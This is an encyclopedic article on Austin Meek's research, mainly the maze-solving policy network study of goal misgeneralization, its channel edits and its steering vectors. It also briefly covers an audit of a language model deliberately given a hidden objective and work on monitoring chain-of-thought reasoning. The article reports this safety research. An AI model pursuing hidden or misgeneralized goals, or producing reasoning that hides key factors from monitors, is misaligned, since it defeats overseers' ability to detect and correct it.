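# Austin Meek's work on a maze-solving network and on auditing hidden objectives

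## Austin Meek's part in the two studies, and the maze agent

Austin Meek is an AI safety researcher who co-authored two studies of the goals that trained AI systems pursue. An ongoing problem in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is that training can only reward what a system does, while its developers also care about its goals. A system may behave well throughout training and still have learned a goal that leads it to act differently when conditions change.

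The first study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), examined the inner workings of a small neural network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes and had learned unintended goals. In the second, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a language model a hidden objective and tested whether investigators who had not been told the objective could find it. Meek is one of the second study's many co-authors.

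### Meek's work and stated views

Meek is a PhD candidate at the University of Delaware and has done computational neuroscience there alongside the safety work. On a personal website, Meek describes the current work as researching how to monitor and control AI systems and building evaluations for "digital minds", meaning artificial systems that might matter morally for their own sake. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the Digital Sentience Consortium fund this work. Longview Philanthropy hosts the consortium, which, according to *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, supports work on the possible consciousness, sentience and moral status of AI systems.

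The website also gives two reasons for monitoring. Systems that catch misaligned behaviour protect people now, and each catch helps researchers understand how present alignment methods fail, so that they can improve the next ones. The second benefit is harder to get, because an alarm can stop a bad action without showing what in the training produced it. To learn that, somebody has to investigate the model. Meek is interested in doing so with both black-box methods, which use only a system's inputs and outputs, and white-box methods, which look at its internals, and the maze study used both.

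Some of Meek's later research concerns the written reasoning that many language models produce before they answer (their "chain of thought"). Meek did this work as a scholar at MATS, a research mentorship programme. A common test adds a hint to a question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If the answer stays the same, this test reveals little about the reasoning. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, by Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, therefore also measures whether the reasoning lists every factor needed to solve the task, and combines the two measures into one score. Some models looked faithful on the usual test but were still hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors.

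### Who did what on the maze paper

Ulisse Mini is the first author of the maze paper, and Alex Turner proposed and supervised the project. Asterisks mark Mini, Peli Grietzer, Mrinank Sharma and Meek, four of the six authors, as equal contributors, but their entries in the list of contributions differ considerably. Mini wrote code and built the tools for editing and displaying mazes. Grietzer handled the behavioural statistics and much of the data analysis, and Sharma drafted most of the text. Meek's entry is "Helped with writing, ran additional analyses, created figures." The paper does not specify which analyses Meek ran, so readers cannot safely credit Meek with a particular result.

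The project was well under way before Meek's name appeared on it. Mini and Grietzer were working under Turner at MATS years before Meek was there, and the team published its main findings as forum posts from March 2023 onwards. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) is a series of four of these posts. TurnTrout is Turner's forum name, and Meek is not an author of any of the four.

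The paper followed in October. According to its announcement, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Sharma, Meek and Turner wrote it, based on three of the earlier posts. The announcement also mentions a few new experiments, including a quantitative study of retargeting, which means editing the network's internals so that the mouse heads for a square the researchers choose. It credits Turner with making the heat maps for that study. Meek may well have worked on other parts of the study, but the record doesn't show whether this happened.

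According to the paper's acknowledgments, MATS supported Mini and Grietzer, while Meek had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that pays for much independent AI safety research. The fund's report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a $40,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid for turning finished forum research into academic papers with help from external writers. The maze work was one of the two projects the grant covered. The report does not name the writers, but the description fits what Meek did.

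The fund's managers hoped that academic critics would make alignment research more rigorous, and that hired writers would save senior researchers time. They also worried that better ways of steering models could speed up the development of more capable AI. Zhang guessed that they had made the right decision.

At the time of that report, Zhang and colleagues believed that no conference or journal had formally published the paper. Mini and colleagues posted its only version, which is 46 pages long, on 12 October 2023, and its public record lists no venue. Other researchers have still used it. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, for instance, starts from the paper's findings to study how such an agent picks between targets.

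Meek later co-authored a position paper with six others, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026). It calls for a standing system for checking research on the internal workings of neural networks. It cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study then found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a comparison. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a shared platform where replications, negative results and criticisms can accumulate after a paper appears. The maze paper would be a fairly easy candidate for this kind of checking, since its code, its data and the network it examined are all public.

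### The agent

Meek and the other authors used a mouse that Langosco, Koch and colleagues had already trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco's team had adapted the maze game from Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate a new level each time. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds the maze in a simplified form, traces the idea for the experiment to a 2019 proposal by the researcher Evan Hubinger. He suggested building a navigation task in which the reward always lies in the same place, then seeing whether the agent learns to seek that place instead of the reward.

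The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and a piece of cheese is somewhere in the maze. Mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and walls fill the rest of the grid around the smaller ones. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares. The mouse gets a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode, and it gets no other reward.

A *policy network* controls the mouse. This is a neural network that takes in an agent's observation and gives a probability for each possible action. Here the observation is a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the whole maze, and the five actions are up, down, left, right and stay put. The network has no memory, so its choice at each step depends only on the current image.

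The network has 3.5 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each part of the image matches each filter. The intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular input are called *activations*. The activations from one filter form a grid, called a *channel*, that keeps the rough layout of the image.

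The 15 layers come in three blocks of five, and each block halves the width and height of the grids. The first block reduces the 64 by 64 image to 32 by 32, and the second reduces it to 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues focused on a point inside the second block, about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. Each channel still resembles a coarse map of the maze, so a person can see whether its high values are where the cheese is. The match is never exact, because each cell of the map covers a little more than one and a half maze squares in each direction.

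The network keeps its map-like layout through the last block, then combines everything into action probabilities. A second output estimates the reward still to come, which the training algorithm needs.

That algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard method of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The agent plays, and the algorithm adjusts the network in small steps to favor actions that turned out better than expected. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks this way, each on 100,000 generated levels and for 200 million time steps. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right square for the first network, anywhere in the top-right 2 by 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15. The maze paper deals mostly with the fifth network, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

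Mini and colleagues chose this network because it sometimes visibly pursues an unintended goal, it is too big for a person to understand simply by reading its parameters, and its world is easy to draw. Too little training does not seem to explain its odd behaviour, because when Mini trained a new network the same way, its average reward on the training mazes quickly rose to about the maximum of 10 and stayed there.

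### Goal misgeneralization

When the cheese is somewhere other than the top right, where it was during training, the trained mouse sometimes takes the shortest route to it, as an ideal agent always would. Sometimes it instead walks past the turning and continues towards the top right.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. A mouse with that kind of failure would bump into walls or turn in circles in the new mazes, whereas this mouse navigates them without trouble but arrives at the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only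 cause accidents.

Their formal definition tries to say what "competent pursuit" means. Take a path τ that the agent follows in the new environment. There are two ways to account for it. Perhaps an agent with some goal produced it, or perhaps it came from a mere "device", a fixed rule for acting that is not optimizing anything. Each account gives the path a probability:

A(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

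D(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is the weight given beforehand to each goal or device, and p(τ | R) is high when the path scores well on R. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward but A(τ) is greater than D(τ) on average over its paths. A mouse that walks straight to the corner fits "reach the corner" very well and an arbitrary rule rather badly, so it counts as goal misgeneralization. The authors calculated both quantities for a small grid world, but for the maze they relied on observing the agent's behavior.

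Two conditions have to hold before this can happen. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn a real skill rather than memorize sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy, another target that correlates with the reward in training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet, but they don't guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run right and mostly ignored the coin when it was anywhere else. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

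The maze network that Meek and the others studied is a less clear-cut case than the coin. If the cheese is always in the very corner square, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn exactly the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. But if the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region, a mouse that stopped in the corner would often miss it, so the network must have learned something about the cheese itself. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the agents still tended to go to the corner. This tendency weakened as the region grew, but location kept influencing the agents until the region was quite large.

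This mouse is neither simply a cheese-seeker nor simply a corner-seeker, and behaviour alone may not show which description would fit. Langosco and colleagues concede that other objectives could explain what their agents did. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and they ran further experiments to show that "move right" was the better account. A plausible proxy was enough for their purposes, but Mini and colleagues wanted to know which goals the network had and where in its activations they could be found.

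## When the maze agent goes to the cheese

Whether the mouse goes to the cheese or continues to the top-right corner depends on the maze. Mini and colleagues wanted to know which features of a maze matter, so they generated 10,000 random mazes and ran the mouse once in each. In many mazes the cheese is on the way to the top-right corner, so the mouse doesn't have to choose between them. They therefore kept only mazes with a *decision square*, the square where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split. They also excluded mazes with the cheese in the 5 by 5 region where it had been during training, because they were interested in unfamiliar situations. This left 5,239 runs.

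The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. Someone who always guessed that it would reach the cheese would be right that often, so a useful prediction method has to be more accurate.

### Three distances

Mini and colleagues tried 11 measurements of the maze, mostly distances between landmarks. On their own, six of them predicted the outcome better than the constant guess and five did slightly worse. Many of the six overlap heavily, and the authors settled on three:

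- *corner distance*, in a straight line from the cheese to the top-right square
- *walking distance*, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- *visual distance*, in a straight line from the decision square to the cheese, ignoring the walls

They combined these in a logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, then

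log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ · corner + b₂ · walking + b₃ · visual

The fitting procedure chooses the four b values that best match the known runs. Mini and colleagues fitted the formula on 80% of the runs, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The formula was right 82.4% of the time, which reduced wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. All three distances had negative coefficients, so the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of them was longer. Some errors are unavoidable, because the mouse picks each move at random from the network's probabilities and might act differently in a second run.

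The authors infer from this that the network has at least two goals, since the mouse can find its way to either place, and that features of the maze affect which one it pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn (2023) also found agents pursuing a mixture of goals in a different simple environment, but their choice was often inexplicable.

Predictable choices don't necessarily come from several goals that switch on and off, though. A mouse could put one fixed value on the cheese and another on the corner, and discount each for the time it takes to get there. Its choices would vary from maze to maze and walking distances would predict them, yet its priorities would never change. This mouse would have no reason to care about visual distance, since it can't walk through walls. The only behavioural experiment Turner proposed before the project began was to check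 whether visual distance matters once walking distance is taken into account.

### Does visual distance matter?

In the main text of the paper, Mini and colleagues answer yes. They describe the pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual closeness, even though the network sees the whole maze at once. The numbers give this claim rather thin support:

| Distances in the regression | Accuracy |
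|---|---|
| Corner, walking and visual | 82.4% |
| Corner and visual | 81.9% |
| Corner and walking | 81.7% |
| Corner only | 77.3% |
| Walking and visual | 75.9% |

The predictions get 0.7 percentage points worse without visual distance and 0.5 points worse without walking distance. But cheese that is a long walk away also tends to look far away. The correlation between the two distances is 0.886, where 1 is a perfect match, so each can largely substitute for the other. Adding either one to corner distance improves the predictions a good deal, but adding both improves them very little further. This makes it hard to tell which one the network responds to.

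A commenter had raised the general problem under Mini and colleagues' first forum post, in March 2023. When predictors overlap, a regression can misjudge how much each one matters and even give a coefficient the wrong sign. The regression in that post used four predictors and was right 83.3% of the time, on a set of mazes where always making the same guess was right 69.1% of the time. The fourth predictor, the distance from the decision square to the top-right region, had a positive coefficient, so the mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was further from that region. Mini and colleagues had expected the opposite and admitted that they were confused.

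In reply to the commenter, they calculated how much the overlap inflates the uncertainty of each coefficient. Values above 4 are a warning sign, and walking and visual distance both came out at about 4.65, while corner distance was fine at 1.05. They also repeated the regression many times to see whether any signs flipped. In the paper's version of this test, with 2,000 random splits of the data, the three chosen distances were the only ones that never changed sign. (The paper prints one coefficient for visual distance as positive, but a minus sign has probably gone missing, since it is negative in the other regressions on this network.)

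The authors dropped the fourth predictor as a statistical artefact. When used alone, it had a negative sign and did no better than the constant guess, but its sign was positive alongside the other predictors. Another commenter thought the positive sign made sense. If a long walk to the cheese puts the mouse off, a long walk to the corner should too, so the mouse should go to the cheese more often. The mouse with fixed values would also behave this way, so the authors may have discarded a real influence.

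Stable signs are reassuring, but 2,000 splits of the same 5,239 runs share most of their data and so would share any chance patterns in it. The authors ran a harder test by repeating the analysis on a second set of 10,000 runs. Most of the results held up, but visual distance failed to predict anything in certain regressions, and the authors wrote in the forum discussion that they were not sure why. In the main text, they mention only that their conclusions held on another dataset. They are more careful in the appendix, where they express strong confidence in walking distance and caution about visual distance.

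The results were similar in the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Mini and colleagues ran the regression on 13 networks, including the main one, with about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for corner distance and walking distance were negative in all 13. The coefficient for visual distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

Meek and his coauthors also tested the effect of walking distance more directly. They edited a maze to lengthen the walk to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, then read off the network's action probabilities. The mouse became far less likely to head for the cheese. Because only the route had changed, this is a small experiment and not just a correlation, although the paper illustrates it with a single pair of mazes.

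Corner distance is the strongest predictor of the three, and it may be better evidence against the mouse with fixed values than visual distance is. When the cheese is far from the corner, the decision square usually is too, so a mouse that only minds delay should go to the cheese more often, but the real mouse goes less often. Mini and colleagues describe one maze where it makes a detour of four squares to reach cheese near the corner, and another where it won't make a detour of two squares for cheese further from the corner.

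One reader found this surprising, because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere in the image. The team responded with heat maps of 10,000 mazes, which showed a clear but non-linear relationship between the cheese's position and the mouse's success. They added that the maps were not direct evidence of causation.

The simplest single-goal account looks wrong, with or without visual distance, but more elaborate ones are still possible. For example, if being near the corner were worth a little at every step, the mouse would lose less by taking a detour close to the corner than one far away, and a single fixed goal could produce much of the same pattern. The regression also has only two outcomes, cheese or no cheese, and sometimes the mouse ends up at neither the cheese nor the corner. Mini and colleagues warned that its goals are richer than those two.

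### Reward and shard theory

The maze project was partly a test of *shard theory*, the view that a trained agent ends up with several goals ("shards"), each triggered by situations like those in which pursuing it earned reward. In training, the mouse got its reward when the cheese was close to the corner and, by the end of the run, close to the mouse. Shard theory therefore suggests that both kinds of closeness should make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese, and broadly they do.

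TurnTrout writes in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* that team members recorded their predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight. This matters because a theory that allows any number of goals, with any triggers, could be made to fit almost any behaviour afterwards. One of their predictions from shard theory was an effect of visual distance, which is the effect with the weakest support.

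In the discussion under Mini and colleagues' post, Turner concluded that the network had learned several goals, not all of which maximise reward on their own. Turner argued that this refuted the most confident versions of a common view, that training selects whichever goal earns the most reward and the network's built-in leanings (its "inductive biases") only break ties. Going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward when the cheese is always in the corner square, but not in the 5 by 5 setting. If reward came first, Turner argued, training in that setting should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese, but it produced one that doesn't reliably go to either place.

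A commenter asked whether anyone held the view being criticised. They argued that a network that memorised the right moves for every training maze would also get full reward, so if inductive biases only broke ties, training should nearly always produce such a network. The commenter had never seen anyone predict that, and thought inductive biases clearly do more than break ties.

Turner's argument has another difficulty. "Head for the top-right region, then go to any cheese nearby" would earn full reward in the 5 by 5 setting, so training would not favour "always go to the cheese" over it. The mouse's behaviour in new mazes is therefore compatible with selection for reward, as long as selection can produce a compound like this one. Turner could fairly answer that shard theory describes just such a compound. Turner's argument does work against the idea that the network must have learned either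 the cheese or the corner as its only goal.

Later work with other maze agents gives some support to a more unified picture. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never been trained to reach, and counted which it reached first. For each agent they gave every object a score, and assumed that

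P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the pairs that Brown and Young had held out when fitting them. The training did not require the agents to be this consistent. But each preference was an average over 100 mazes, which would hide any effect of the objects' locations, and location seems to influence the mouse.

### Channel 121

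An agent's choices can also mislead an observer about its goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, agents facing an ambiguous choice seemed to prefer an object of the right colour to one of the right shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version and evaluated them on more than 10 million episodes. They attributed the behaviour to how the agents had learned to detect the object, so the apparent preference was at least partly a matter of perception. Finding this out from the outside required a great many agents.

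In July 2023 Jan Betley instead looked at the activations of the cheese-seeking mouse's network, in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a final project for a training programme called ARENA. Betley made two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other, and looked for activations that differed a lot between them. Channel 121, in the last convolutional layer, stood out. Its activations added up to 36.7 when the mouse should go up and 1.9 when it should go right.

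Betley then collected mazes in which the mouse stood on a decision square and the channel's total was above 30. With the cheese in its usual region, the path to the cheese led up in 99.5% of 1,000 mazes, and the mouse nearly always went up. With the cheese elsewhere, the path to it led up in only 39%, but the mouse still went up in 95%. In the other 61%, going up led to the top-right corner. The later layers apparently used the channel as a "go up" signal in both cases, although it was reliable only in mazes like the training ones. Betley cautioned that decision squares in the familiar mazes are closer to the cheese and the corner on average, which probably exaggerates the contrast.

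So far this is a correlation, and some other part of the network might have been sending the mouse up. To check, Betley put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes, where going up is seldom useful, and set every activation in channel 121 to zero. The mouse's success rate rose from 40% to 52%. It found the cheese in 157 mazes where it had failed before, and missed it in 35 where it had succeeded. The mazes were 15 by 15 because the mouse hardly ever reached cheese in that corner of the largest ones.

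This is good evidence that the channel helps cause the mouse to go up, but not that Betley had found the mouse's goal of reaching the corner. The channel carries a direction, which sometimes leads to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and something earlier in the network must determine which. Channel 73 behaves almost identically for "go right", and several others seem to favour particular directions. Even with channel 121 off, the mouse missed the cheese in nearly half of the mazes.

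Betley's hypothesis was that many components each push for a direction, and the last layers add up the pushes and follow the strongest. A commenter pointed out that this was basically shard theory. Betley agreed that it fitted pretty well but hadn't had shard theory in mind while writing, which makes the match a little more interesting than if Betley had set out to confirm the theory.

Betley offered what the post calls a "wild guess" about why some components push towards the corner. Perhaps the mouse first learned to go to the corner and only later to look for the cheese, and training stopped once it succeeded every time, before the old habit had disappeared. Brown and Young later saw something similar in agents trained on one target and then another. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first target, even when the new target didn't share them. However, their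 two stages had separate rewards, while the mouse had the same reward throughout, so testing Betley's guess would require examining the mouse's network at different points in its training.

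## Editing the network to change where the agent goes

The mouse's choices suggest that it has more than one goal, but they can't show where in the network a goal is. To find out, Mini and colleagues changed some of the activations in the 128 channels about halfway through the network while it was running, let the later layers finish the calculation, and checked whether the mouse acted differently. None of these edits required further training.

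### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Grietzer found the first useful channel by looking through them one at a time. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When he set the channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse became slightly less likely to go for the cheese, and the rest of its behaviour seemed unchanged.

The team then moved the cheese around and watched all the channels. In eleven of them, including channel 55, the high values moved with the cheese. Mini and colleagues call these the cheese-tracking channels. The team picked them out by eye, so other channels may carry the same information in a form that is harder to see.

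The channels' high values might follow the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, or the channels might also carry other information, such as where the walls are. The authors checked both possibilities by *resampling*. They ran the network on one maze and replaced the values in the eleven channels with those from a second maze. If the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and the channels carry only its location, the swap should change nothing. If the cheese is elsewhere in the second maze, the mouse should act as though the cheese had moved there.

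Across 200 mazes, substituting values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The mouse often ignores cheese anyway, so the first figure doesn't need to be close to 100%. For example, when the values came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right. The second figure should be about zero, and Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also have a weak influence unrelated to the cheese's location.

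A second measure was less favourable. For 30 mazes, the authors calculated how much the action probabilities changed on average over every open square, and they repeated this with eleven other channels chosen at random:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

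As predicted, moving the cheese matters for the cheese-tracking channels but not for the others. However, a swap that keeps the cheese in the same place still has 70% of the effect of a swap that moves it. In Mini and colleagues' forum post, Turner thought these numbers were "a bit weaker" than they should be if the channels carried only the cheese's location.

The authors offer two explanations. The first is that they had probably selected channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse, so any swap would disturb it more. A little evidence supports this. Replacing channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% or 0.31%, depending on where the cheese was, while replacing channel 52, which they chose at random, changed them by 0.06% in both cases. They also point out that the average can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares. This could explain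 why the swaps often changed the choice at the decision square but hardly moved the average. Neither explanation rules out that the channels carry something besides the cheese's location.

### Sending the mouse to a chosen square

If high values in channel 55 attract the mouse to the cheese, a high value somewhere else in the channel should attract it there instead. Turner had this idea, which the team calls retargeting. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although it sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores cheese. They chose 5.5 by trying a range of strengths on one maze. They also tried editing all eleven channels at once, setting one activation in each to +1.0.

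Mini and colleagues measured the results with what they call the *normalized path probability*. If the shortest route from the start to a square has n steps, and the network gives the correct moves along it the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

normalized path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This is the geometric mean of the step probabilities. If a route has three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the mouse has a 0.36 probability of making all three moves, and the cube root of 0.36 is about 0.71. Taking the root corrects for the length of the route. A mouse that makes each correct move with probability 0.9 has a 35% chance of walking ten steps without a mistake, but a 1.5% chance of walking forty. The normalized figure is 0.9 in both cases.

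On 13 by 13 mazes, the average score over all the squares the mouse could be sent to was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These scores are not success rates, though the paper sometimes calls the measure the probability of successful retargeting. If a square is 20 steps away and its score is 0.695, the mouse has less than a 0.1% chance of walking directly there. It might still arrive after pausing or turning back, which the measure ignores. The researchers also removed the cheese from these mazes to make the results less noisy, so the mouse was not also drawn toward real cheese.

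The only success rates available are one team member's estimates. When a reader asked how often retargeting worked in the corners of the largest mazes, the team member estimated 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but hadn't run the statistics.

The scores fall as the target gets further from the route between the start and the top-right corner, from about 0.9 on the route to below 0.3 at 25 steps away. This is partly because the mouse rarely goes to squares far from the route anyway. To allow for that, Mini and colleagues divided each score by the score for the unedited network. The ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edits helped even far from the route, but they often weren't strong enough to overcome the mouse's habits.

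Moving the real cheese to a square attracted the mouse there more strongly than any of the edits did. Meek and coauthors infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they haven't found. That seems likely, but some of the gap may exist because the edits raise only one value per channel, while real cheese produces a whole pattern of values.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

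Turner's first idea for an edit, before the team found channel 55, was simpler. The network processes two images of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, with the mouse at the start in both. Subtracting the activations for the second image from those for the first gives a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that researchers can later add to or subtract from the network's activations to change its behaviour. This steering vector is called the cheese vector.

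Mini and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary network that has only two activations. If these are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is

(1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1)

Subtracting (1, 1) while the mouse is at the start gives (0, 2), exactly what the network would compute with no cheese, so the edit is trivial there. But the team calculated the vector once, at the start, and then subtracted it wherever the mouse went. Suppose the activations at a later square are (4, 1) with cheese and would be (2, 1) without it. The subtraction now gives (3, 0), which matches neither, and the later layers may not respond to it sensibly.

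Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. When the team added random numbers of a similar size instead, the mouse behaved somewhat incoherently, so the cheese vector's effect was not just due to disturbing the network.

Adding the vector had almost no effect. Grietzer suggested that the vector changes whether the network detects cheese at one place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese from the network, while adding it would only strengthen a signal that was already clear. If so, the vector from one maze should work in any maze with cheese in the same place, even if the walls are different. The team found that it worked when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position and usually failed when the cheese was farther away.

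The mouse often behaved exactly as it did in a maze with no cheese. In a few mazes it didn't, so hiding the cheese is a good but incomplete description of what the vector does.

A commenter expected subtraction to work almost anywhere in the network. Erasing the cheese from the image would hide it from the agent, and subtraction should have the same effect at any layer that is still mostly decoding the image. The layer where subtraction stopped working would then be where the network starts to plan its moves.

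Turner later tried the method on the 14 other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Beforehand, Turner gave an 80% probability that it would clearly work on at least seven. It worked on every network that ever detoured to reach the cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the 2 by 2 network and less clean for the 14 by 14 one.

Turner also made a *top-right vector*. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more likely to go to the top right when a path led all the way into the corner, so Turner opened such a path in a maze, ran the network with and without it, and took the difference. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there, and Turner didn't know why. The vector often worked in other mazes too, though vectors from small mazes could send the mouse to the middle of a large one. Adding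 the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector had both effects at once.

### Belief or motivation?

The team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter under the forum post asked why it wasn't the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. The distinction matters because a false belief can redirect an agent without changing what it wants. If somebody moves a café's sign to the next street, thirsty people will walk to the wrong place without becoming any less thirsty.

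One reply from the team was that "motivation" is shorthand for whichever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that moves with the cheese. Channel 55 belongs to that part, so editing the channel edits the motivation. On this view, every motivation is built from simple operations, none of which looks like wanting on its own.

Another reply was that the channels have different effects. Editing channel 88 redirects the mouse much as editing channel 55 does, but editing channel 42 has a very different effect, apparently limited to certain parts of the maze. If all the channels just supplied the cheese's location to one cheese-seeking process, they should be more or less interchangeable. The team suggested that each channel starts its own pursuit of the cheese under slightly different conditions.

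The first reply settles the question mostly by definition. The second could be real evidence, but Mini and colleagues admit in the same post that they don't yet understand how the later layers use any of these channels. Most of the other results fit the commenter's reading well. The cheese vector has much the same effect as hiding the cheese. The mouse also tends to ignore edits far from the top-right corner, as it does real cheese there, so whatever makes it favor some places over others apparently still operates after the edit. The experiments show fairly convincingly that the team could change where the mouse looked for cheese, but they give much less evidence about whether the team could change how much it wanted cheese.

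The commenter also worried that editing the beliefs of a smart agent with complicated plans would not give reliable control over it, because nobody could predict what it would do with the new belief. The commenter would reserve the word "values" for any parts of an agent that did allow such control. The team accepted the point about beliefs and added that the main attraction of the work was learning how training produces motivations and how they are structured, not redirecting a highly capable AI.

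### An agent with several targets

The maze has only one kind of object to find, so it can't show how a network would keep track of several. A master's project at the University of Cape Town studied this in 2026 using Heist, another Procgen game. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. The network had five convolutional layers instead of 15.

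The researcher placed each of the four objects in turn at the same spot in a simple maze and recorded the activations as the agent walked towards it. Largely the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. In one layer, the activations for different objects rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956. The network had no dedicated blue-key or gem channels comparable to the mouse's cheese-tracking channels.

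If the level helps determine the target, raising or lowering every activation in a layer by the same amount might change which object the agent goes for. The researcher tested this in a maze without locks, where the agent could go to any object first. Normally it collected the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it choose the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. This controlled the agent much more precisely than steering vectors like those in the maze study.

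Strongly negative activations seemed to mark the areas the agent still had to visit, and they faded as it collected each object. When the researcher set the activations for chosen areas to zero, the agent avoided those areas even though nothing blocked its way.

The mouse may have dedicated channels because it has only one object to find. The comparison can't confirm this, because the game and the size of the network changed along with the number of targets, and most of the results come from one network at one point in its training.

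The project's write-up also warns that an edit can reliably redirect an agent through a different mechanism from the one the agent normally uses to choose a target. This may be true of the +5.5 in channel 55, since the authors tuned it for its effect on the mouse's path. The problem is less likely to affect the resampling test because its values come from real mazes, although combining values from two mazes is itself unusual.

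### From mazes to language models

The team hoped that steering vectors would also work on language models. They could compare a model's activations on a prompt that encourages kindness with those on one that doesn't, then add the difference while the model writes. Turner first gave a 60% probability that such edits could quickly remove or change a language model's values. He lowered it to 35% after other vectors failed on the mouse, then raised it to 65% in March 2023. That August, Turner, Mini, MacDiarmid and three others, but not Meek, published a steering method for language models.

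Turner called himself "extremely prescient" about how important this technique would be after Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration in which altered activations made its model keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. He also considers the maze paper under-cited. He says he made the 60% forecast well before anyone had used steering vectors on language models, but the maze paper itself cites 2022 work by Subramani and colleagues that extracted steering vectors from language models. Turner's group was early, though not first, and its forecast that the method would carry over was a good one.

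Steering has since turned out to be less dependable than the early results suggested. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict when it will work. They made steering vectors from many pairs of contrasting answers, using 38 datasets and six models, and compared the distance between the two groups of activations with the scatter within each group:

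signal-to-noise ratio = (distance between the group averages)² / (total variance within the two groups)

This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vectors shifted the models' answers. The authors caution that this is only a correlation and that they tested only multiple-choice questions. The correlation still suggests one reason the cheese vector was so easy to find. The two images used to make it were identical except for the cheese, while two texts that differ in honesty or kindness usually also differ in other ways.

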